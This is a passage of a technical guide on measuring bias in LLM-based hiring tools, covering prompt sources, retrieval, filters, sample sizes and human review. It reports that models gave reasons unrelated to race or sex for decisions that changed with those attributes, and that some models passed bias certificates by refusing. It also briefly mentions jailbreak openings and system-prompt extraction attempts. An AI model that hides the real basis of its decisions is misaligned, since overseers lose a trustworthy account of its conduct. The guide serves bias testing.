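τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

In a scenario about organ transplants, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the patients A, C, B, D when the system prompt described the user as Black, and A, B, C, D when the description was in the user's message instead. The two rankings agree on the order of five of the six pairs of patients, so Kendall's τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The user's race has no bearing on which patient should get an organ first. When the description was in the system prompt, the model also answered in an unrequested imitation of African American English.

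A tester may not see all of these instructions. The model's developer, the vendor and the customer can each add some, and Neumann and colleagues note that each party usually sees only its own. The logistics company can ask the vendor to record the full text that its application sends to the model for each test case. If the developer adds hidden instructions, the company can test their effect only by examining the model's answers.

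### Memory and conversation history

ChatGPT can store a user's name and use it in later conversations. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, published in October 2024, describes a test of whether the name changes the answers. The test measures what OpenAI calls first-person fairness, which is fairness to the chatbot's user rather than to someone the user asks about. A chatbot that tutors or advises people can treat its own users unequally, whereas bias in a hiring assistant mainly puts applicants at risk.

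The researchers submitted the same requests under names associated with men or women and with four racial and ethnic groups, and had a language model compare the answers. The study covered six models and 66 tasks. Overall, the quality of the answers did not vary with the name, and fewer than 1% of the differences that names caused reflected a harmful stereotype. In one example, an older model was asked for simple "ECE" projects. It suggested early childhood education projects when the user was named Jessica and electrical and computer engineering projects when the user was named William.

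At such a low rate, any one conversation is unlikely to be affected, but a widely used chatbot could still give many stereotyped answers. If stereotypes affected even 0.1% of answers, a chatbot that gave a million answers a day would produce 1,000 stereotyped ones. Users would rarely notice, because they don't see the answers other people get.

The study dealt mainly with English text and common American names, and a chatbot may have other information about its user besides a name. OpenAI has continued this kind of testing, with first-person fairness evaluations in its safety report on GPT-5.5 and its report on GPT-5.6. These evaluations are useful to someone choosing a model, but a vendor that adds its own prompt and memory has to test the model with those additions.

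Stored preferences can also act as proxies. In some tests, Neumann and colleagues replaced the explicit label with a user's likes, habits and values. These indirect descriptions generally moved the models' rankings further from the default than the labels did, so deleting sex and religion from an application's memory may achieve little.

In a hiring assistant, the recruiter's conversation history with the application matters more than the recruiter's identity. Suppose she mentions on Monday that the last manager over 50 left after three months, and the application saves this as a note. On Thursday she asks it to score new applicants, and the application sends the note to the model with every CV. A test from a fresh account would miss the resulting age gap in scores. The tester should run the same CVs once with an empty history and once after a fixed, realistic conversation.

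### Retrieved documents and filters

AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, ran a pilot in 2025 in which outside firms tested 17 applications, 13 of which used retrieval. In a common retrieval design, the software converts each document and the user's request into lists of numbers that represent their content, then fetches the documents whose numbers are closest to the request's.

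This search can introduce bias even if the model treats every document impartially. Suppose the assistant fetches interview notes on the three past applicants who most resemble the new one. A CV with a long career and a 1992 graduation date will tend to bring up notes on older people. If the company's managers rated those people lower, the model receives three unfavorable sets of notes with the older applicant's CV and three better ones with the younger applicant's. Retrieval can also reduce bias, for example by supplying the same written scoring criteria for every applicant to the same job.

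IMDA's guidance on accuracy covers retrieval, but its component tests for biased decisions cover only the model, the system prompt and the input filters. A tester looking for bias therefore has to add a check on retrieval. The simplest check is to submit two CVs that differ only in apparent age and compare the retrieved documents before looking at any scores. If the search normally returns the same five documents for an unchanged CV, but returns only two of them when the apparent age changes, it is sensitive to age. The tester then has to read the documents that differ to see whether they favour one applicant.

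Input filters remove or mask information before it reaches the model. Karvonen and Marks found that information about race could still reach the model after names were removed. They anonymised résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. Howard University and Morehouse College, which have historically served Black students, signalled a Black candidate, while Georgetown and Emory signalled a white one. With Meta's company details in the prompt, the models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. Colleges also differ in prestige and specialisms, so race may not explain the whole difference.

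IMDA recommends testing a filter separately by giving it unfiltered cases and checking its output. The cases for a name filter should include CVs with the name in an email address, a web link or a quoted reference. The filter may also recognise common English names better than Tamil or Polish ones, so the tester should calculate the share of names it misses in each group.

Content filters can create a gap between groups. If a filter blocks any CV containing words related to sexual violence, an applicant who worked at a rape crisis centre gets no score. Discarding missing scores would hide this harm, so the tester should count errors and refusals as outcomes and compare their rates between groups. An output filter can also hide bias by deleting remarks about an applicant's age while leaving the low score that went with them.

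Karvonen and Marks also tried removing the signal inside the model. As a network processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for prompts about Black people and for prompts about white people, and treated the difference between the averages as a direction, *u*. They then adjusted every activation *v*:

*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*) *u*

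Here ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ measures how far the activation lies along the direction, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. If the groups average 3 and 1 on this scale, *b* is 2, and the adjustment moves every activation to 2. The researchers did the same for sex. Gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and never exceeded 2.5, including when the college was the only hint of race. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method looks more dependable than an anti-bias instruction, but it requires access to the model's internal workings, which a vendor that rents a closed model doesn't have.

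### The same decision in different words

An application can reach the same decision about two people and still describe them differently. Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics found this in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), a study of software that summarises case notes for social workers. He took the care records of 617 older people from a London local authority, made a male and a female version of each, and had several models summarise both.

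Google's Gemma model described men's health problems more directly than women's and used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" more often for men. In one pair of summaries, it emphasized an 84-year-old man's complicated medical history and poor mobility, but described a woman with the same record as independent despite her limitations. Meta's Llama 3 showed no differences between men and women on any of Rickman's measures.

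Social workers use such notes to judge how much help a person needs, so women could receive less care if a summary plays down their needs. Rickman did not test whether social workers would make different decisions after reading the summaries. His records came from one authority, and newer models have replaced the ones he tested. But Gemma and Llama 3 produced different results from identical records, so the bias was not an unavoidable result of summarising.

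*The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) looked for similar differences in financial advice. Mahajan had GPT-4o write 31,734 answers for invented Indian users who all made the same request for advice. The smallest set varied sex, age, education, employment and location, which gave 2 × 13 × 6 × 3 × 3 = 1,404 profiles. A second set added caste, and a third added 777 districts. The profiles did not state anyone's finances. Along with its advice, the model had to estimate the user's wealth, income and savings before and after the user followed the advice.

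In the smallest set, GPT-4o estimated that men started with 60.1% more than women and would have 46.8% more after taking the advice. These averages exaggerate the typical gap because the model gave some older profiles very large fortunes. The median man started with 8% more than the median woman and ended with 20% more. In the set that included caste, the model projected lower resources for users from disadvantaged castes and tribes than for those in the general category. Its estimates for users with no stated caste were close to those for the general category.

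When the prompts included the user's district, the average gap between men and women after the advice fell to 7.9%. Mahajan concludes that the model relies more on sex when it has no geographical information. That may be right, but the paper's breakdown of the dataset shows only one age in the district set, while the other two sets covered 13. Because the gap grows with age, the lack of older profiles could explain part of the fall.

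An adviser could avoid much of this guesswork by asking users what they earn and own. A vendor can add a short form with these questions to the application, then repeat the test to see whether the advice still differs when the finances are the same.

The advice itself is harder to compare. In a model judge's assessments, men more often received suggestions about investing and starting businesses, and women about saving, low-risk products and community support groups. Human reviewers agreed with 97% of a sample of 200 assessments. Yet a simple count of financial keywords showed little difference, probably because the same word can appear in very different advice, such as "Consider shares once you have an emergency fund" and "put half your savings in shares".

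Mahajan also reports that the answers to matched men and women had an average text similarity of only 0.44, on a scale where 1 means the same words in the same proportions. This difference can't be attributed to sex, because she collected only one answer per profile, and two answers to the same man might differ just as much. She tested only GPT-4o, but SmarterArticles' *Same Question, Smaller Answer* (2026) cites a study of 33 models in which Richard Foltyn and Jonna Olsson found an average gender gap of 1.8 percentage points in the share of savings that the models recommended putting into stocks.

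Testers can't tell whether a model's decision was biased from the explanation it gives. Karvonen and Marks searched models' stated reasoning in conditions where interview rates differed by race or sex, and found no mention of either. They also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex. In every case, the model gave other reasons for its decision.

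To compare summaries, the company can write yes-or-no questions in advance, such as whether a summary mentions the applicant's leadership experience. The person or model judging the summaries should see them with names, pronouns and dates masked.

In a hypothetical test, a company's assistant summarises 100 CVs under a man's name and again under a woman's. It recommends the same people both times, but mentions leadership in 62 summaries under a man's name and 47 under a woman's. When the company resubmits the CVs with the man's name unchanged, the count falls to 60. The 15-summary gap between the names is much larger than this variation, so the company has a fault to fix even though no recommendation changed.

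### Testing the application as a whole

IMDA recommends starting with output testing, which examines only the application's answers. The tester uses the finished product as real users would, with every filter and document in place. Component testing then examines the application's parts to find the cause of a problem. It is also useful when the answers look fine, because one fault can hide another.

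Testers first need to write realistic test cases. For the logistics company, these are complete CVs of normal length, submitted through the recruiter's screen for a real vacancy. Pasting the CVs directly into the model would leave the application untested.

The tester then makes altered versions of each case. IMDA distinguishes direct changes, such as replacing "male" with "female", from changes to proxies, such as a line about completing National Service, which in Singapore suggests that the applicant is a male citizen. The tester should also cover the combinations of attributes that the company chose in advance.

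Each version of the CV, including the unaltered one, needs several runs. IMDA suggests measuring how often a decision changes and how serious each change is, since a two-point shift matters more if it takes an applicant below the cut-off. The direction of the changes also matters. Suppose that making 200 applicants look older reverses 18 recommendations, and resubmitting the original CVs reverses 10. Those 10 look like noise if they are five gains and five losses. But if 15 of the 18 are losses and three are gains, older applicants have lost 12 recommendations overall, which the noise doesn't explain.

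IMDA's guidance includes a case from the pilot. MIND Interview, a Taiwanese start-up, sells a tool that scores job candidates' answers to interview questions. The testing firm Asenion created synthetic candidates who differed in sex, race and combinations of the two, and gave them all the same set of answers. It compared the groups using impact ratios (also called selection-rate ratios) and the four-fifths rule. AI Verify Foundation says the pilot's organisers did not seek access to the test results, so the case illustrates how to design a test but is not evidence that the tool is fair.

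Fixed answers make the result easy to interpret. If candidates give the same answers and one group consistently scores lower, the profile must be the cause. But a tool could pass this test and still penalise real candidates for differences in how they write or speak. Someone working in a second language may use shorter sentences, and someone from a culture that discourages boasting may say "we" about work they led. If candidates speak their answers, transcription software may make more mistakes with some accents.

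To find such bias, the tester needs answers from real people in each group and assessors who rate the answers without knowing who gave them. The tester can then compare the tool's scores across groups for answers that the assessors rated equally good. This is a form of parity test, so its result depends on the quality of the assessors' ratings.

An impact ratio can also miss a bias that fixed answers would reveal. In an invented example, a tool scores the same 100 answers for two groups, with a cut-off of 70. In group A, 50 answers pass. The tool deducts three points from every answer in group B, which pushes five answers below the cut-off, so 45 pass. The impact ratio is 45/50 = 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold despite the deduction. The average difference between matched scores shows the three-point penalty, so the tester should report it beside the ratio.

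### Tracing a gap to one component

Once output testing has found a gap, the tester can study a component by testing it separately from the rest of the application or by running the application with and without it, both of which IMDA describes. The second method shows how the component interacts with the others.

Suppose the logistics company prepares 100 pairs of CVs. The applicants in each pair have the same qualifications and relevant experience, but first names and dates suggest that one is 30 and the other is 55. The vendor runs every pair several times through each of five versions of the assistant. The assistant retrieves interview notes on similar past applicants, and a filter removes names before the search and the scoring. The score gap is the younger group's average score minus the older group's.

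| Version of the assistant | Gap in points |
|---|---|
| Model alone, with a plain request for a score | 1 |
| Model and system prompt | 1 |
| Model, system prompt and retrieval | 7 |
| Complete application, with the name filter added | 4 |
| Complete application with retrieval switched off | 1 |

The company had set a limit of one point before the test, so the complete application fails. Adding retrieval raises the gap by six points, but removing it from the complete application lowers the gap by only three, because the name filter was already cancelling the other three. A tester who had only removed components from the finished product would have underestimated the fault in retrieval.

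The system prompt seems harmless on average, but its effects on different vacancies might cancel out. The vendor should therefore compare scores for each vacancy before ruling out the prompt as a source of bias.

The vendor can then find out what is wrong with retrieval by swapping the fetched notes within each pair, so that the model reads the older applicant's CV with the younger applicant's notes and vice versa. If the gap reverses, the notes are causing it. If the gap stays the same, the vendor should look at how the model treats older applicants when it receives any notes, regardless of their content. Reading a sample of the notes may explain the problem, for example if those fetched for older applicants contain lower ratings from past managers.

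In that case the company should repair retrieval rather than look for a stronger name filter. The filter helps because old-fashioned names no longer steer the search towards notes on older people, but graduation dates and long careers still do. Removing dates as well might narrow the gap further, but it would also remove information the recruiter may need and leave the managers' ratings in the system. A better repair is to take the interview notes out of the searchable documents and give the model the same agreed criteria for every applicant to a job.

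After the repair, the vendor should rerun all the CV pairs through the complete application, because testing retrieval alone could miss a new interaction with the filter or the prompt. The company also needs to repeat the tests for sex, ethnicity and the combinations it chose earlier, because the new criteria might close the age gap but open one between men and women, for instance by rewarding uninterrupted employment.

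The summaries need another test, since they may have drawn on the same notes. The company should also include pairs in which one applicant is clearly better qualified. If the repaired assistant gives both a 70, the age gap may have closed only because the scores no longer distinguish good applicants from bad ones.

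## Deciding how many outputs to test and what a clean sample proves

Suppose the vendor repairs retrieval, reruns the 100 pairs of CVs, and finds neither an age gap nor an offensive summary. The first result is much better supported than the second. A moderate number of cases is enough to estimate an average gap between groups. But if the assistant writes something seriously discriminatory about one applicant in 10,000, a test of 200 CVs will probably miss it, so finding no offensive summaries is almost no evidence about that risk.

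### Why no test covers every output

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) estimate that there are roughly 1 followed by 10,000 zeros possible inputs of up to about 2,000 tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test.

Each input also has many possible answers, because the model normally picks each token at random from a list of weighted options. The temperature setting controls how often it picks less likely tokens. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to one prompt and found no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. A tester should therefore use the same settings as the live product.

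Conversations multiply the possibilities again. If a recruiter could plausibly reply in three ways at each of ten turns, there are 3^10 = 59,049 possible conversations, even if the assistant always gives the same response to the same preceding messages.

Testers therefore have to work with samples, usually small ones. In the AI Verify Foundation's pilot, most testing firms used a few hundred cases, although two used tens or hundreds of thousands.

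### Rare failures and the 10,000-prompt figure

Let *p* be the probability of a serious failure on each CV, such as advising the recruiter to reject a woman because she is pregnant. The assistant then handles a CV without failing with probability 1 − *p*. If the CVs are independent, it handles all *n* of them without failing with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability that the test shows at least one failure is

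1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With a failure rate of 0.01%, or one in 10,000, a test of 10,000 CVs shows a failure 63% of the time. On average such a test produces one failure, but some tests produce two or three, and 37% produce none. To find the number of CVs that gives a chosen probability *c* of seeing a failure, the tester solves for *n*:

*n* = ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *p*)

A 95% chance of seeing a 0.01% failure takes about 29,960 CVs, and a 99.99% chance takes about 92,100.

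Two guides for testers give a number that is too low by a factor of nine. In a guest article in AI Verify Foundation's report on the pilot, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes that catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence takes approximately 10,000 prompts per risk category. IMDA repeats the figure in its Starter Kit. With 10,000 prompts, a tester has a 99.99% chance of catching a failure only if it occurs at least 0.09% of the time. Mohiuddin used the figure to argue that brute-force testing is impractical, and the correct number strengthens his argument.

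The same formula shows what a clean test proves. The tester asks how high the failure rate could be before a clean result became surprising, which usually means a probability below 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 300 CVs produce no failures, the true rate could still be near 1%.

| Clean cases | Highest failure rate not ruled out, at 95% confidence | Chance that the test would have shown a 0.01% failure |
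|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 0.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 95% |

IMDA recommends at least 30–50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100–200 for a wider one. Samples this size may cover the main variations of a topic, but they are too small to rule out failures that affect one applicant in 100. For the most serious harms, such as illegal content, IMDA sets a threshold of zero failures, but warns that an application that meets it may still fail in edge cases.

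Readers comparing two test reports should check how each calculated its limit. Nazeri and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method that gives both a lower and an upper limit. After a clean test, its upper limit is 1 − (α/2)^(1/*n*), where α is the accepted chance of error. With α at 5%, the limit after 300 clean cases is 1.2% rather than 1.0%.

If a test finds a failure, the vendor may fix it and rerun the same prompts. A clean second run shows that the fix works on those prompts, but the rule of three no longer applies, because the vendor has adjusted the application to them. The tester needs new prompts to set an upper bound on the remaining failure rate.

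### How many cases a gap between groups requires

When a parity test compares selection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no gap. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning it detects a real gap of this size 80% of the time.

| Selection rates | People needed in each group |
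|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 385 |
| 50% and 45% | 1,560 |
| 50% and 48% | 9,800 |
| 50% and 49% | 39,200 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many people. With 100 applicants in each group, a company would detect a difference between rates of 50% and 45% about 11% of the time, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be very weak evidence that the rates are equal.

Testing combined groups requires a much larger sample. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and disability status produce 2 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 80 groups. With 1,560 people in each, the test needs about 125,000 applications, which is more than most employers receive.

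Perturbation tests need far fewer cases because they compare each CV with an altered copy of itself. Suppose the logistics company submits 1,000 CVs in a younger and an older version. The assistant recommends 500 of the younger versions and 480 of the older ones. In 40 pairs it recommends only the younger version, and in 20 pairs only the older one. The other 940 pairs get the same decision twice, so they don't affect the comparison. If age made no difference, the 60 changed decisions would be equally likely to go either way. The test statistic is

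*z* = (40 − 20) / √(40 + 20) = 2.6

This is above 1.96, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the company had instead compared 1,000 younger applicants with 1,000 different older ones and found the same rates of 50% and 48%, *z* would be only 0.9. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 2 percentage points in the older group's favor to about 6 points against it. With separate groups, other differences between the applicants obscure the effect of age.

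At this rate of changed decisions, a paired test would need about 1,200 pairs to detect a two-point gap with 80% power, while a parity test would need 9,800 people in each of two separate groups. A company looking for indirect discrimination still needs the larger parity test.

Resubmitting unchanged CVs doesn't reveal all of an assistant's ordinary variation, because models also react to small edits that don't alter the meaning. *Compared to What?* (2026) therefore uses paraphrases as a baseline. If changing the age on the CVs reverses 60 decisions, 40 in one direction and 20 in the other, and rewording one sentence also reverses 60, 30 in each direction, only the imbalance of 40 to 20 is evidence of age bias. The paper also cites recent work that uses the same random draws for both versions of a prompt, so that chance can't cause a difference between them. This requires control over how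 the model picks its tokens, which vendors of closed models rarely give testers.

### When a thousand prompts count as two hundred

The formulas above assume that the cases are independent. Test prompts often aren't, because testers build them from templates. If a tester writes 50 CVs and makes 20 versions of each by changing the name and the town, the versions of one CV will tend to get similar results. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

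design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of versions of each template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 20 versions and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 208 independent ones. If all versions of a template always passed or failed together, the 1,000 prompts would be equivalent to 50 independent ones. A clean result would then be consistent with a failure rate as high as 5.8%, rather than 0.3%.

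Repeated runs of the same CV cause a similar problem. Suppose the true age gap varies between pairs of CVs with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the measured gap for a single pair varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. The standard error of the average gap is

√[4² / pairs + 3² / (pairs × runs)]

Running 100 pairs once gives a standard error of 0.5 points, while running 10 pairs ten times takes the same number of requests but gives a standard error of 1.3 points. The 95% margin of error is about one point in the first case and 2.5 points in the second. The company set its limit at one point, so ten pairs would be too few no matter how many times it ran them. Even with 100 pairs, the company could conclude that the true gap is within the limit only if the measured gap were very close to zero.

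Running the same inputs repeatedly helps to find rare failures that occur at random, but not failures that specific inputs trigger every time. In one assistant, every CV might have a one in 10,000 chance of triggering an offensive remark on each run. In another, one CV in 10,000 might trigger it every time because of an unusual phrase. Both have an average failure rate of 0.01%. If the tester runs 100 CVs 100 times each, the chance of seeing a failure is 63% for the first assistant and 1% for the second.

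Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found many failures of the first kind. They put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models that their developers had trained to refuse such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each request, always choosing the most likely token, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% produced at least one. Phi-4 looked about as safe in the single-answer test, at 1.0%, but its share rose to 27% with repeated sampling. The study covered harmful requests rather than bias in ordinary work, so the percentages don't transfer to a hiring assistant, but a test with one answer per CV could likewise miss such failures.

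A tester should therefore use most of the test runs on different CVs. Repeat runs are most useful for the CVs that seem closest to producing a failure, such as those whose summaries already mention the applicant's age.

### Many comparisons and hidden subgroups

If a tester compares each of 79 groups with a reference group and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, about four comparisons will look significant even when the assistant treats everyone alike. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. This makes real gaps harder to detect, so keeping 80% power for a difference between 50% and 45% would require about 3,600 people per group instead of 1,560, or about 290,000 across the 80 groups.

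Michael Kearns and colleagues proposed a different approach in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017). The title refers to systems that look fair on each listed attribute while treating some combination of attributes unfairly. Instead of testing every combination separately, the auditor searches for the worst one. For selection rates, the quantity to maximise is

(share of people in the subgroup) × (difference between its selection rate and the overall rate)

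Kearns and colleagues showed that this search is closely tied to the known machine-learning problem of finding a rule that predicts somewhat better than guessing, even when no rule predicts perfectly. The auditor can train a simple classifier to predict the assistant's decisions from age, sex, ethnicity and disability alone. If the classifier finds a set of people whom the assistant rejects unusually often, that set is the suspect subgroup. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) explains that the search is hard in the worst case, but standard machine-learning methods can usually do it. It also cites a 2019 follow-up, which found that systems adjusted to be fair on single attributes often remained substantially unfair to groups defined by combinations of attributes.

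A search through many combinations will usually turn up an apparent disparity by chance. To guard against this, the company can search half of its applications for a disparity, then use the other half to test only the subgroup it found. The second test makes one comparison instead of hundreds, but it works only if the second half contains enough members of the subgroup.

The method assumes that the company has recorded the relevant attributes and that the classifier can describe the group being harmed. It also gives little weight to small groups. A 40-point gap for 0.5% of applicants scores 0.002, while a one-point gap for half of applicants scores 0.005. If the company has reason to worry about a small group, it should test that group directly.

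### Samples unlike real use

A sample supports conclusions only about the kind of cases it came from. Three hundred clean results on two-page CVs in standard English don't establish an upper limit on the failure rate for four-page CVs or for applicants who write in a second language. Angell and colleagues found that even ordinary rewrites of a request, not meant to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

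Stratified sampling, which draws a set number of cases from each chosen group, helps when the tester suspects which groups the failures affect. Suppose 5% of applicants ask for a disability adjustment, and the assistant fails on 1% of their CVs and on no others. The overall failure rate is 0.05%, so a random sample of 300 applicants has a 14% chance of including at least one failure, while a sample of 300 applicants who asked for an adjustment has a 95% chance. To estimate the overall rate from a stratified sample, the tester weights each group by its real share of applicants. This assumes the tester knows those shares and has chosen the right groups.

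Red teaming searches for inputs that cause failures. Finding one proves that the failure is possible, which a small random sample may never do. But if a red team succeeds in 40 of 500 attempts, it doesn't follow that 8% of real requests would fail, because the team chose inputs that were likely to succeed. When the team finds nothing, the result is reassuring only if its members tried the things that real users do. A team of security experts might spend a week trying to extract the system prompt and never ask, as a recruiter might, whether a mother of three would cope with night shifts.

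Simulation makes large samples practical by using software to generate realistic cases. For Changi Airport's chatbot, one of the applications in AI Verify Foundation's pilot, Guardrails AI created profiles of typical users with the airport's help, then used language models to write prompts for them. The failure rates from simulation apply to real use only if the simulated users behave like real ones. Prompts written by one model also tend to resemble each other, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of prompts.

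Even a large simulation measures rare failures imprecisely. Mohiuddin gives "1 critical per 5K runs" as an example result. If that rate comes from a single failure in 5,000 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends from about one in 200,000 to one in 900.

### Forecasting failures that the test did not show

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures in a large deployment from a much smaller test. They estimate the probability *p* that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, even if it hasn't done so yet. They then convert each probability into a score:

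ψ = −log(−log *p*)

Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly along a straight line. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. A test of 1,000 queries shows how risky the top 0.1% are, and the line predicts the top 0.001%, which would matter in a deployment with 100,000 queries. If the model answers each of *n* queries once, the probability of at least one failure is

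1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

The team tested the method on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Its forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The largest deployments were about 1,000 times the size of the test.

A vendor could use the same method on CVs, for example by estimating how likely each one is to produce a remark about the applicant's age. The vendor would have to assume that future CVs come from the same population as the test CVs and that the line continues beyond the data. The first assumption would be wrong if the vendor sold the assistant to a hospital after testing it on warehouse applicants. The method also depends heavily on which ten CVs score highest, and nobody has shown that it works for bias.

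Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful answer to a single query using importance sampling, which needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing in their experiments. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and correct for the alteration. Suppose a particular harmful answer has a probability of 0.01% in the original model and 10% in the altered one. Each time it appears, the tester counts it as 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001 of a failure. If it appears 50 times in 500 samples, the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.01%. The technique assumes that the altered model produces the same kinds of harmful answer as the original, and it requires access to the model's internal workings.

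Nazeri and colleagues also search for harmful answers, but they add up the probabilities that the original model gives to the ones they find. Since the search may have missed others, the total is a guaranteed minimum for the probability of a harmful answer to that prompt. A tester can use it to prove that a failure is more common than a vendor admits, but not to prove that the failure is rare.

### What a bias certificate guarantees

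Chaudhary and colleagues developed certificates for counterfactual bias, which is bias that appears when only the group named in a prompt changes. Each certificate starts from a set of prompts that differ only in the group, such as one about a man and one about a woman in the same profession. The software adds the same random opening text to every prompt in the set and uses another program to check the answers for bias. It does this with 50 random openings and calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of an unbiased result.

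The best certificates put the probability of an unbiased output between about 93% and 100%, so a bias rate of up to about 7% remained possible. Fifty clean samples produce this range, since 0.025^(1/50) ≈ 0.93, and even a perfect model could not have done better without more samples.

The certificates were more informative when they revealed a problem. On prompts about professions, GPT-4 gave unbiased answers 99.8% of the time without added text. When the added openings came from jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training, the average interval for that rate fell to 80–96%. An ordinary benchmark would have missed this weakness, although the models tested are now old.

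A certificate covers only the kind of prompts from which the software sampled. One based on random openings doesn't cover jailbreaks, and neither kind covers CVs. The result also depends on what the judging program classifies as bias, and on the prompts about professions its classifications matched those of human reviewers in only 76% of cases. Some models scored well by refusing to answer, which would be useless in a hiring assistant. *Lumos* (2025), a later framework, describes the same kind of test in a general language for specifying prompts. A tester could in principle use that language to define a set of prompts closer to real applications, but would still have to show that real applications resemble it.

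### Reporting a clean result

"No bias found in 3,000 tests" omits what counted as bias, how the test cases were chosen and how high the rate could still be. A better statement would be that the assistant made no discriminatory remark about 3,000 different applicants, drawn at random from last year's warehouse applications and each tested once at the live settings, so the rate for such applicants is below 0.1% at 95% confidence. For an average gap, the company should report the estimate with its confidence interval and the smallest gap the test could reliably detect.

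Multiplying the limit by the expected number of cases converts it into a number of failures. If the logistics company receives 2,000 applications a year, a rate of 0.1% means two discriminatory remarks. If the vendor's customers together screen two million, it means 2,000. The same clean test may therefore be enough for the company but far too small for the vendor.

When even two such remarks would be too many, gaining confidence through sampling requires testing many more outputs. The vendor can instead restrict what the assistant can write. If its summaries contain only exact quotations from the CV, each under a heading from the agreed criteria, a program can check every summary and block any other text. The assistant could still choose quotations unfairly, but this would appear as an average difference between groups, which the company can measure with a smaller sample.

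## Placing human reviewers and testing whether they help

Recruiters at the logistics company read the assistant's scores before they invite anyone to an interview. They are humans in the loop, people who review an AI output before it takes effect. Twelve of the 17 applications in AI Verify Foundation's pilot had a human in the loop. EU law will require providers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible. But a recruiter who sees one score at a time may have no way to notice a bias in the scores, and she may have the same bias herself.

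### Four jobs for people

People can contribute to bias testing in four ways, and being good at one of these jobs doesn't make someone good at the others.

| Job | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Define unfair outcomes and label cases | Unjustified job requirements, and harms that standard measures ignore | Harms that nobody in the room has experienced or thought of |
| Check a model judge | Biased outputs that the judge passes and harmless ones that it flags | Errors that the judge and the checkers share |
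| Review decisions before they take effect | Offensive remarks and mistakes about an individual applicant | Small penalties spread over many applicants |
| Audit a sample of final decisions | Gaps between groups, including any that reviewers created | Very rare failures |

The first job needs people who know the work. AI Verify Foundation gives the example of software that summarises colonoscopy reports. A standard quality score may give every fact equal weight, but a summary that omits the number of polyps can be useless to a doctor. A warehouse supervisor could similarly explain that a summary can leave out a hobby but not a forklift licence. The Foundation adds that organisations underestimate how much of their experts' time testing will take.

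The company should have different people write the criteria, review the scores and audit the results. If one manager does all three and believes that older people adapt slowly, that bias could go uncorrected at every step.

### Why one output rarely shows bias

A recruiter who sees that a 55-year-old applicant scored 64 can't tell whether he would have scored 67 if he were 30. The assistant's explanation won't help much, since the models that Karvonen and Marks tested gave other reasons for decisions that changed with race or sex. Bias is plain in some single outputs, such as a summary that calls an applicant too old to learn new software.

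Experience doesn't enable a recruiter to detect a small, consistent bias in an AI assistant's scores. Suppose equally qualified applicants' scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the assistant deducts three points from everyone over 45. A statistical test would need about 174 applicants in each age group to have an 80% chance of detecting the penalty. To notice it from experience, a recruiter would have to remember all those scores and compare only people with similar qualifications.

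Reviewers therefore need to see cases in pairs or pools. For a paired review, the company gives them two summaries of the same CV, one written for a younger applicant and one for an older one, with ages and dates masked and the order randomised. The reviewers choose the more favourable summary. If they choose the younger applicant's in 70 of 100 pairs, chance is an unlikely explanation, even though no single pair would prove anything. For a pooled review, they look at a month of scores and decisions by age group, alongside the applicants' qualifications.

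### Review after automatic screening

Reading everything is expensive, so companies often let a model judge, a language model that scores another system's outputs, choose what people read. Suppose the vendor screens 10,000 summaries this way and 100 of them are biased. The judge catches 90% of the biased summaries and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

flagged = 0.90 × 100 + 0.05 × 9,900 = 90 + 495 = 585

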